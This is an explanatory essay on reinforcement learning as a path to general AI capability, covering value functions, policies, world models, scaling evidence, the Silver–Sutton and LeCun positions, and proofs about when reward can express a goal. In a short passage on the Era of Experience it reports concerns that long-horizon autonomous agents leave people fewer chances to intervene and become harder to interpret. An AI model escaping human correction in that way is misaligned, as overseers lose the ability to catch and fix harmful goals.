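# Reinforcement learning with value functions, policies and world models as a route to general capability

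## Agents, rewards and what an agent can learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible over time. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. Since the 1990s the method has produced programs that match or beat strong human players at backgammon, chess, Go and poker, and engineers have applied it to robot hands and data centre cooling. AI companies now also use it to train language models that have already learned from human text.

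An agent can learn to estimate how well things will go from here (a value function), how to act (a policy) and what its environment will do next (a world model). The larger claim is that agents that learn these things keep improving as their memory, computation and experience grow, and that this eventually leads to general capability, meaning competence over a wide range of tasks. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect agents that learn mostly from their own interaction with the world to reach superhuman ability. But a program can get steadily better at chess without getting better at anything else, so the claim needs separate evidence for improvement and for breadth.

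### The loop

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) sets out the standard account, in which time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new observation. The agent's experience is the growing record of these observations, actions and rewards.

For a robot arm that moves objects, the observations might be joint angles and velocities, the actions might be motor voltages, and the reward might be +1 for each object put in its place, minus a small penalty for jerky movement. For chess, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, so the agent may make forty moves before it receives a nonzero reward.

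Sutton and Barto treat whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, even though they are physically part of the robot, and so does the calculation of the reward, because it defines the task. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, instead has the agent compute its own reward by comparing its situation with a goal. The two descriptions are equivalent as long as the agent cannot tamper with the calculation.

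An agent often observes only part of its situation. In a maze, it may see only what is in front of it, and the same view of a door could appear in many places that each call for a different move. A "state" is a description complete enough that knowing what happened earlier would not improve predictions of what comes next. When an observation is less complete than that, the agent has to remember some of what it has seen and done.

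### Return and discounting

A reward measures one step. The quantity to maximise is the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 1 to the return if it comes one step from now, 0.9 if it comes two steps from now and 0.81 if it comes three steps from now.

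Murphy gives two reasons for discounting rewards. The first is that it keeps the return finite when the interaction never ends. A reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9, instead of infinity. The second is that it favours getting rewards sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after a delay of 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, while with γ = 0 only the next reward counts. We can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so an agent with γ = 0.9 plans as if it will last about ten steps, and one with γ = 0.99 as if it will last about a hundred.

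In this formula, the terms after r₁ add up to γG′, where G′ is the return from the next step onwards, so G = r₁ + γG′. Nearly every algorithm in the field relies on this property, which makes it possible to estimate the return at one step using an estimate for the next.

### Three things to learn, in one corridor

Take a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with an exit beyond C. The agent starts in A and can move left or right (moving left from A leaves it in A). Leaving C through the exit brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one complete run from start to finish. Every other move brings 0. With γ = 0.9, the three learnable things look like this:

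| Cell | Value function: return to expect | Policy: what to do | World model: after moving right | World model: after moving left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | move right | in B, reward 0 | in A, reward 0 |
| B | 0.9 | move right | in C, reward 0 | in A, reward 0 |
| C | 1 | move right | out, reward 1 | in B, reward 0 |

A value function is a learned estimate of the return an agent can expect from a situation. An agent at C gets the reward immediately, so the value of C is 1. The reward comes one step later from B, so the value of B is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The value of A is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes reward as an immediate measure of performance and value as a long-run one. An agent in the corridor needs the long-run measure because moving right brings a reward of 0 from both A and B, even though B is the better place to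 be.

Values depend on how the agent behaves. The values in the table are for an agent that goes straight to the exit. For an agent that flips a coin at every step, the values of the same three cells are about 0.43, 0.52 and 0.74, because it wanders and reaches the reward later. A Q-function assigns a value to taking an action in a given situation. From B, moving right and then continuing to the exit gives a return of 0.9, while moving left first gives 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73.

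A policy is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action or, more generally, to a probability for each possible action. It is the only one of the three that an agent strictly needs in order to act. An agent with only the middle column of the table would do well in this corridor.

A world model is a learned predictor of what the environment will do next, including rewards, given the agent's actions. Some writers also use the term for predictive knowledge in a large network that has no separate predictor to run forward. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls the first kind explicit and the second implicit. The corridor table is an explicit model. Oh's main argument for having a world model is that it can be reused. If the reward moves from the right end of the corridor to the left, the policy and the values are wrong in every cell, but moving right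 from A still leads to B, so only the model's reward entries need correcting.

An agent with a world model can work out the values by starting at the exit and reasoning backwards, then get the policy by picking the move with the best result in each cell. But an agent that has only the values of the cells (0.81, 0.9 and 1) cannot use them to choose a move, because they don't specify which move leads to C. It also needs either a world model or a Q-function. Model-free methods learn a policy, a value function or both from trial and error without a world model, while model-based methods learn or use a world model as well.

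Tables are enough for three cells. But backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and an agent will visit only a tiny fraction of them, so in practice a neural network replaces each column. The network estimates each entry by generalising from positions the agent has met to similar ones it has not, and these estimates can be wrong.

### How this differs from learning from examples

In supervised learning, somebody supplies the right answers. A supervised data set for the corridor would hold three pairs (A, right; B, right; C, right), which a program could learn very quickly. The reinforcement learning agent receives only rewards, and in A it gets 0 whether it moves right or left. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes reinforcement learning as a weaker form of supervised learning for this reason, with a single number in place of an explicit target. Even the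 reward of 1 at the exit only evaluates what the agent did, without showing whether another action would have been better or which earlier moves deserve the credit.

Pretraining a language model is similar to supervised learning, except that nobody has to label the data. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed body of human text, which already contains the right answer at every position. Its predictions don't change the text it trains on next.

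An agent's data depend on its own behaviour. The coin-flipping agent needs 12 steps on average to leave the three-cell corridor, where 3 would do, and 10,100 to leave a corridor of 100 cells. An agent that has learned to always move left never sees the reward, and further training on its own record will not teach it that an exit exists. So an agent must sometimes try actions that look worse than the best one it knows. It also has to decide how often to do so, a problem that does not arise in pretraining on a fixed text.

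Collecting its own data also creates a statistical problem for an agent. Most supervised learning theory assumes that data points come independently from one fixed source. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* that this assumption fails here because every change in the policy changes what the agent sees next.

The same dependence also attracts people to the method. A better agent reaches situations that a worse one never would, so the supply of useful data can grow with the agent's ability. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics from 2024, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof therefore didn't learn from experience alone, and Silver and Sutton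 treat the difference between human data and experience as one of degree, since a dog learns entirely from experience but people are a large part of that experience.

### Memory, computation and experience

In the claim that agents improve with more resources, "resources" includes memory, which is everything the agent can store. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers in its networks, hold what it has learned. Its replay buffer stores past experience for it to train on again. Its context holds the recent observations and actions that it can take into account when it acts.

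Computation is the arithmetic that goes into training updates, which are small adjustments to the parameters, and into planning, which is the use of a model to compare possible futures before acting. The unit for counting it is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. For agents that learn a Q-function, Rybkin and colleagues estimate the training total as

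C ≈ 10 × N × B × σ × D

where N is the number of parameters, B the batch size (how many stored steps go into one update), σ the number of updates per environment step and D the number of environment steps. A network of one million parameters that makes one update per step, with batches of 256, thus uses about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs over a million steps. The usual multiplier for language models is 6. It is higher here because each update has to run the networks forward several times.

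Experience is the number of steps the agent takes in its environment. Steps in a simulator count if the simulator is the environment in which the agent has to perform, as a chess program's board is. Steps that the agent generates with its own learned model count as computation instead. Oh calls a sequence of steps from the real environment a trajectory and one from the model a rollout. One common test on Atari video games limits the agent to 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play.

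To show that one resource can replace another, we have to hold performance fixed and compare how much of each resource is needed to reach it. The measure of performance may be the average return. In games it is often Elo, a relative rating in which a 400-point gap gives the stronger player expected odds of ten to one.

In the corridor example, all values start at 0. The agent walks straight from A to the exit, and as it leaves each cell, it sets that cell's value to the reward plus 0.9 times the current value of the next cell. After one trip, only C has a correct value, because B's value was still 0 when the agent updated A, and C's was still 0 when it updated B. A second trip corrects B and a third corrects A, for a total of nine steps. An agent with a replay buffer can store the three steps of the first trip and repeat the updates twice without moving, which saves six steps of experience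 but uses a little memory and some extra computation.

On simulated control tasks, Rybkin and colleagues found that agents that make more updates per step need fewer steps to reach a given return, so computation can replace some experience. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, found that larger networks also reduce the number of steps, so memory can replace some experience too, although a larger network needs more computation at every update. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that larger versions of Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model, scored higher and needed less interaction, across sizes from 12 million to 400 million parameters.

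In the formulas fitted by Rybkin and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues, more updates and larger networks reduce the data an agent needs, but only towards a fixed minimum. This is as one would expect, since replaying old steps cannot show an agent parts of the environment it has never visited. Extra updates can even do harm if the other training settings stay the same.

An agent with a model of the corridor can plan by looking three moves ahead each time it acts, so it doesn't need to store any values. This saves memory but takes more computation at every decision, while a stored policy uses more memory and less computation. An agent with a good model can also practise on simulated rollouts instead of real steps, but only as far as the model is accurate.

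The best balance between computation and new experience depends on how much of the budget each uses. Rybkin and colleagues write the total budget as C + δD, where C is the amount of computation, D is the number of environment steps, and δ is the number of units of computation that one step counts for. On a physical robot, δ is large because every step takes real time and wears the hardware, so it is worth training many times on each step. In a fast simulator, δ is small, and collecting new experience may use less of the budget than training more on old experience.

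## The argument for this route

Trading one resource for another at a fixed level of performance is useful engineering, but supporters of this route expect much more. They think that performance itself keeps rising as all three resources grow. Their case is scattered over essays, papers and interviews, mostly by Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, and his former student David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

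1. Any goal can be expressed as a reward to maximise.
2. In a rich environment, an agent needs a wide range of abilities to collect a lot of reward.
3. In the long run, general methods that use more computation beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.
4. The supply of human data is limited, while the supply of useful experience grows with the agent.
5. General methods of this kind can learn value functions, policies and world models.

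Therefore an agent's ability keeps growing with its memory, computation and experience.

The premise about abilities is a version of what Silver, Sutton and two colleagues called the reward-is-enough hypothesis in 2021. Even if true, it describes only what an agent needs to score well. An agent could fail to acquire those abilities and keep scoring badly, like the one in the corridor that always moves left and never finds the exit. So the premises about computation, data and learning have to show that a real agent would acquire them.

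### The Bitter Lesson

The premise about computation comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay in which Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling price of computation. With a fixed amount of computing power, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program, so researchers tend to do that during a project of a few years. But if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the same budget buys about ten times as much after five years and a hundred times as much after ten. A method that can use the extra power then overtakes one that can't.

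Sutton gives four examples. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, though learning a value function through self-play also mattered. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and neural networks with even less built-in knowledge later did better still. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes. Each time, in Sutton's account, the built-in knowledge helped at first and then held the field back, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning. He thinks researchers should build only the methods for making discoveries into agents, not what people have already discovered.

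Only the essay's Go example closely matches the route the larger argument recommends. Learning played little part in the 1997 chess program, and the speech and vision systems learned mainly from examples that people had labelled. The essay is therefore good evidence for relying on computation rather than hand-built knowledge, but much weaker evidence for choosing reinforcement learning over other ways of using computation.

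Large language models use enormous amounts of computation, but they also learn from human text. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview by two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls them both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They are a positive example because text from the internet let companies scale up computation as never before. But the internet is finite, and he expects the dependence on human knowledge to hold these models back eventually. That expectation is a forecast, so it isn't evidence for the lesson.

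The essay's claim is also hard to test because "the long run" has no end date. When a hand-built method is ahead, a supporter can always reply that the general method needs more time. A fairer test would run both with several amounts of compute and check whether the general method improves faster and at what point it overtakes the other. The winning methods also kept some built-in knowledge. Convolutional networks, which Sutton counts among the successes in vision, build in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Sutton doesn't object to prior knowledge in principle, but he complains that researchers who spend their time on it tend to neglect learning.

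### The Era of Experience

The premise about data is the main subject of Silver and Sutton's 2025 paper. They divide recent AI history into an era of simulation, when reinforcement learning mastered games and other closed problems, and an era of human data, when most of the field moved to language models because they could do so many different things. They expect experience to be the main source of improvement in the next era.

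They make two claims about the limits of human data. The first is that most of the high-quality sources that could still improve a strong model have run out or soon will, and that progress from supervised learning alone is "demonstrably slowing". They give no figures for this. The second is that no data set contains a theorem that nobody has proved. This is true, but a new theorem may follow from known facts that nobody has yet combined, so a model that has learned those facts might still reach it, especially if it can check its attempts.

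Companies can also generate artificial training data, but Silver and Sutton argue that a strong agent will quickly outgrow any fixed procedure for producing it. Self-play in Go avoids this problem because the opponent improves whenever the agent does. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, added that somebody has to decide which artificial data are good. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, a company would need experts who understood the problem well enough to write the data, unless the drone learned from its own flights. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, countered that some newer self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation, successfully. Javed asked in reply how many engineers it took to build and repair the simulator. He wants agents to learn their own simulators, which they could then correct from experience.

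Silver and Sutton describe four features that would set the new agents apart.

The first is that agents would have long streams of experience. A typical chatbot carries little or nothing over from one request to the next, but a health assistant of this new kind would follow a person's sleep, activity and diet for months and adjust its advice to the trends. It could accept worse results in the short term to get better ones the following year.

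The agents would also act in and observe their environment, rather than only exchange text with people. They might operate a computer through the same screen and keyboard that people use, run code, steer a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

Silver and Sutton also want rewards to be grounded, meaning that they come from the consequences of the agent's actions, such as changes in resting heart rate for a health assistant or exam results for a tutor. Companies often train language models on the judgement of people who rate an answer before anyone has acted on it, and an agent that learns this way can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. People can still supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting that a cake was good after eating it, but an expert's approval of the recipe wouldn't count. Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network choose and combine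 these signals according to what the user wants, so that the agents stay useful for many purposes.

Finally, agents would plan and reason about experience, and not only in human terms. An agent could use a world model to predict how a user's heart rate would change if it recommended joining a gym, and compare that with the prediction for recommending a health podcast. Silver and Sutton worry that agents that imitate human reasoning will inherit human mistakes. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and further reasoning in the same terms would not have corrected the mistake without experiments.

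The paper credits AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, with "potentially unlimited scalability" in network size, experience and thinking time. But it acknowledges that such agents "did not leap the gap" from simulation (closed problems with one precisely defined reward) to reality (open-ended problems with many vague rewards). So the best evidence for steady improvement came from closed problems, which matter least for general capability.

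They are optimistic because agents can now operate computers and reinforcement learning now works on open-ended reasoning problems. But the computer-using agents they cite, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are built on language models. Human data therefore provided much of what let agents move to open-ended problems, and whether they could have done so through experience alone remains an open question.

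Another difficulty for the premise that experience grows with the agent is that physical experience takes time to gather. A program can play millions of games of Go in a day, but a drug trial cannot be sped up in the same way. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this and present it as a possible safety benefit, because it may slow down AI systems that improve themselves. It would also slow the growth of ability just as much wherever the agent needs more physical experience. But they also expect agents that pursue long-term goals on their own to leave people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that move away from human ways of thinking to be harder to interpret. They hope people can correct a bad reward step by step as the harm becomes visible, but they offer no guarantee.

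### Three readings of "keeps improving"

The conclusion of the argument can mean three things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that more resources improve performance on a fixed task. To show this, an experimenter varies one resource over a wide range, adjusts the other training settings at each size, and repeats the runs because luck matters a good deal in reinforcement learning. Larger versions of Dreamer score better, which is evidence of this kind. But if a task has a best possible score, more resources can't raise performance beyond it. For example, an agent that starts in cell A of the corridor can't get a return above 0.81, no matter how much computation it uses.

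On a stronger reading, the improvement is predictable and does not level off. These are separate properties. Suppose that performance follows the formula

P = M − k × C^(−b)

where C is computation, M is a maximum and k and b are positive constants. An experimenter could predict P very accurately, and P would still level off at M. To test predictability, the experimenter fits a formula to small runs, writes down a forecast for a much larger one and only then carries it out. The absence of a ceiling is harder to establish, because an experiment can show only that performance had not levelled off within the range it covered.

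Much also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computation adds 200 Elo points to a game-playing agent. This is how the gain would look by rating and by expected score against the original agent, with a draw counting as half a win:

| Computation | Elo gain | Expected score against the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 50% |
| 10× | 200 | 76% |
| 100× | 400 | 91% |
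| 1,000× | 600 | 97% |

Both columns describe the same agents, but the rating rises in a straight line while the score flattens out below 100%. Steady gains can also require very large increases in computation, as gaining 1,000 points at this rate would take 100,000 times as much.

The most ambitious reading is that the same process produces broad ability, but "the same process" could mean one learning method or one trained agent. AlphaZero used one algorithm for three games but trained a separate network for each, and the chess network couldn't play Go. This shows that the method is general, but not that it produces a general agent. Evidence for a general agent would come from testing one system, with one set of parameters, on tasks that it had not trained on and that its designers had not chosen to suit it. Its results on those tasks would also have to improve as its resources grew. If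 the system had also learned from human text, the experimenter would need a comparison that separated the effect of the text from that of reinforcement learning.

Sutton and Javed appear to want something in between. When asked in the Sequoia Capital interview whether they imagine a single mind that can do everything, Sutton said there would be a single design and many minds. Javed said the world holds too much for any one system to learn (they call this the big world hypothesis), so different copies would learn different things. On this view, generality should lie in the ability to learn whatever a situation requires. A test of that ability would have to put the agent in an unfamiliar environment and measure both how well it performs at first and how fast it improves.

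### World models with little reinforcement learning

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, agrees with Sutton that language models are not enough and that agents need world models and planning, but he disagrees about the role of reward. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, with learning by prediction, without labels or rewards, as the bulk of the cake, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry.

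LeCun argues that reward gives an agent far less information than observation does. The result of a chess game is a win, a loss or a draw, which gives the agent at most about 1.6 bits after perhaps forty moves. A few seconds of video contain vastly more to predict. An agent that learns mainly from reward therefore needs a huge number of trials, which is practical in a simulator but not in a car. LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes an agent that learns a world model mostly by observation and then searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Reinforcement learning has a small role in this design, mainly to correct the agent when its plans turn out badly.

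LeCun and Sutton disagree mainly about where most of an agent's learning comes from. LeCun expects it to come from watching the world, including parts of it that the agent has never acted in, while Sutton expects it to come from the agent's own actions and their results. If LeCun is right, reward may define an agent's goal but teach it rather little. Both approaches use reward and prediction. LeCun's design includes a critic that learns to estimate future costs, and a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. Reinforcement learning agents with world models also train those models largely by prediction.

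Sutton and Javed both think a central piece is missing. Sutton said in the 2026 interview that the field has no instances of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it. This is too strong, since MuZero, which Silver helped build, did so for board games and Atari in 2019. Javed made a more defensible claim, that no system plans with abstractions it has discovered for itself and that existing models mostly predict the next moment. A person planning a trip thinks about flights and cities, not the next second of muscle movement. The premise that general methods can learn world models therefore holds for games, but is unproven for the long-range models the argument depends on.

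### Human data first, reinforcement learning second

Many AI laboratories take a more practical position, pretraining a model on human data and then improving it with reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote in 2025 that its work "underscores the power and beauty of reinforcement learning", because the model developed problem-solving strategies that nobody had explicitly taught it. Silver and Sutton quote this passage with approval.

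The case for starting with human data is strong. A policy that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has one chance in 10⁵⁰ of writing a particular ten-token answer, so it would almost never receive a reward to learn from. A model pretrained on human text already writes sensible attempts, some of which are correct, and reinforcement learning can make those more likely. Silver and Sutton accept that human data reduced the need for exploration. They object that the field also stopped working on value functions, exploration and world models, which they think agents will need once tasks become long and human examples run out.

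Sutton and Javed do not reject pretraining either. Javed said that companies can do as much of it as they want, and that the big disagreement is about what happens afterwards, when people use a model whose parameters no longer change. The dispute is about whether learning should ever stop. Alfred Lin, the other interviewer, pointed out that people learn 10,000 years of accumulated knowledge at school much faster than they could through their own experience. Javed agreed, and said that an agent should meet human culture as part of its experience. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* summarises a harsher criticism from Sutton, that generative AI can imitate but cannot evaluate its own outputs, and so cannot make real discoveries. This is an argument against imitation alone, and has much less force against a model that has also trained on the results of checking its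 own attempts.

The success of these laboratories is ambiguous evidence that reinforcement learning is a route to general capability. It can show that reinforcement learning adds a lot to a pretrained model, and even that the gains are predictable. But when such a model is broadly capable, its pretraining on human text is an equally plausible explanation.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each founded a company on the thesis. Silver's, Ineffable Intelligence, is based in London and was incorporated in November 2025. He became a director in January 2026, after leaving Google DeepMind. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, and that in April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion, Europe's largest seed round, at a valuation of $5 billion. By September it had hired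 four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, three of whom had worked with him on AlphaStar, an agent that plays the video game StarCraft II. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. It is unclear whether Ineffable has published any research results.

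Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab on July 13, 2026, when they left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that the lab wants algorithms that learn in real time without storing or replaying data, which would eliminate the replay buffer. Its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed concedes that today's hardware would probably need more than 20 watts just to hold the parameters in memory, but he expects the goal to become possible in five to ten years. Oak Lab does not appear to have disclosed any funding, although Sutton says in the Sequoia interview that he had talked to the hosts about investing.

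The two founders now seem to disagree about how much is missing. In 2025 they wrote together that existing technology, with the right choice of algorithms, was already a sufficient foundation. A few months later, Sutton said in the abstract of a talk that AI had largely lost its way (Amii, *The OaK Architecture*, 2025). When he launched Oak Lab, he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and asked for "fundamentally new ideas" (Constantin, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026). If Sutton is right, adding computation to existing agents will not be enough, and the premise that general methods can learn everything an agent needs holds only for methods not yet invented.

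In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton pointed to continual backprop, a method for training neural networks that he wants to build on and that he and his colleagues had published in *Nature* a couple of years earlier. That work predates Oak Lab, which does not appear to have published results for an agent of the kind it wants to build. Javed expects performance to get worse before it gets better while the lab explores new algorithms, so poor early results would be only weak evidence against the thesis.

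## Whether reward can stand for every goal

The argument for this route starts from the premise that we can express any goal as a reward to maximise. Sutton wrote this down in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which treats "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum" of a reward. The expected value is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

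This wording leaves open what counts as a goal and whether the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Most algorithms are designed for a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Once researchers specified what counts as a goal and what the reward may depend on, they could prove that the hypothesis holds for a large class of goals and fails for others.

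### The conditions for a reward to exist

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are records of what an agent observed and did. Because chance plays a part in most environments, the preferences also cover gambles between histories. The team proved that a Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

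- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent. "I can't compare them" is not an option.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if the apple is best and the chocolate worst, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as a banana for certain.
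- Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

All the conditions except the one on time come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that preferences meeting them match the expected value of some utility function u. Their conditions would be enough if the reward could depend on the whole history. A designer could then set the reward at each step to the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far, and the rewards would add up to the utility of the whole history.

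Temporal indifference is what allows the reward to depend on the latest step alone. Together with the other conditions, it gives

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where t is a first step and h is the history that follows. This is the formula G = r₁ + γG′ again, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step. If we write it out for two histories A and B with the same first step and subtract one from the other, the reward cancels:

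u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

Since γ is never negative, a shared first step can weaken a preference about what follows, but it can never reverse it.

Bowling and colleagues have also written the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their translation of the hypothesis into mathematics is still open to dispute. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that other translations are possible. For example, Bowling and colleagues count one policy as better than another if its histories are always preferable from some point on. A policy can therefore do worse for a very long time and still count as better, which not everyone would accept.

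### Two doors of different colours

Suppose that a robot paints a front door and then a back door, each either red or blue. The owner wants the doors to have different colours and doesn't mind which is which. At the back door, the robot can't see or remember the front one. A Markov reward then consists of four numbers, one for each colour on the front door (F) and on the back door (B). With γ = 0.9, the possible returns are:

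| Front | Back | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | blue | F(red) + 0.9 × B(blue) | yes |
| blue | red | F(blue) + 0.9 × B(red) | yes |
| red | red | F(red) + 0.9 × B(red) | no |
| blue | blue | F(blue) + 0.9 × B(blue) | no |

The two acceptable returns have the same total as the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable returns were higher than both unacceptable ones, their total would be higher too, so no choice of the four numbers can express what the owner wants. The goal violates temporal indifference because the owner prefers a blue back door after a red front door, but a red one after a blue front door.

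*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each, it proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. One such task is for a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues devised an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, and ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

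If the robot remembers the colour of the front door, standing at the back door after painting the front one red is a different state from standing there after painting it blue. A reward of 1 for using the other colour on the back door then gives both acceptable policies a return of 0.9 and both unacceptable ones a return of 0. This reward is still Markov because it depends only on the current action and state, which now includes the front door's colour. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests using the lack of a suitable Markov reward to detect that a state description leaves out something the task requires.

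If an agent remembered its whole history, reward could express any goal that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. But a sequence of 20 doors, each in one of two colours, has over a million possible histories. The agent would rarely see the same one twice, so remembering everything can make the goal much harder to learn.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that a reward can always pick out a single fixed policy, by giving +1 for each of its actions and −1 for any other. Suppose an owner wants a robot to paint the front and back doors different colors. Rewarding a red front door and a blue back door would satisfy the owner, but if a local rule then required blue front doors, the robot would paint both doors blue. This method also requires the designer to know the right action for every state, which leaves little need for an agent that learns.

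### Goals that memory cannot rescue

Memory does not help when a goal violates one of the other conditions. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping average energy use within a limit. Normal driving earns 5 and uses exactly the limit, fast driving earns 10 but uses 2 units more than the limit, and gentle driving earns nothing and uses 2 units less. The company prefers normal driving to fast driving because fast driving breaks the limit. But half fast and half gentle driving earns 5 on average and stays within the limit, while half normal and half gentle earns only 2.5. Mixing each option with gentle driving reverses the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example to show that reward can't always express goals with such constraints.

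*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Someone may think that justice and mercy both matter but have no way to rank a gain in one against a loss in the other. A reward function has to put both on one scale. An agent still needs some way to choose, but the ranking then comes from whoever wrote the reward, not from the original goal.

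Risk aversion is an easier case. Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in the total strongly enough, its best plan is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. A Markov reward can express this preference if the state includes the first reward, but not otherwise.

The premise that reward can express any goal is therefore false as stated, though reward can express the many goals that meet the five conditions. The larger argument can still hold, because an agent might become generally capable by pursuing only goals that reward can express.

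### Many abilities from one simple reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. The premise about abilities rests on this reward-is-enough hypothesis, which concerns what an agent must be able to do once it has a reward. It is distinct from the reward hypothesis, which concerns the goals a designer can express as reward.

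The simplest example Silver and colleagues give is a reward of +1 for every round pebble an agent collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to recognise pebbles, handle them, find beaches, understand how tides move stones, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and set up a corporation. A squirrel that only has to avoid hunger also needs many skills, such as telling good nuts from bad, remembering where it buried them and misleading other squirrels about the hiding places. They therefore think the choice of reward may not matter much, because many different rewards in the same rich world would require similar abilities.

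Silver and colleagues' main practical example is AlphaZero, which received a reward only for the result of each game. From this reward it learned openings, endgames and the balance between attack and defence, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. This is good evidence that one reward can produce many skills, but they were all skills at one game, and Silver and colleagues accept that their examples are far narrower than the natural world.

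Silver and colleagues only conjecture that an agent would acquire the abilities it needs. They offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and accept that learning can fail in specially constructed environments. An agent that has found a good beach collects a steady reward by staying there, and that reward gives it no incentive to found a corporation.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". That is harsh, but the hypothesis is certainly hard to refute. If an agent never learned language, a supporter could reply that its environment didn't require language, or that the agent wasn't yet good enough at maximising reward. To make the hypothesis testable, supporters would have to specify the agent, the environment and the amount of experience.

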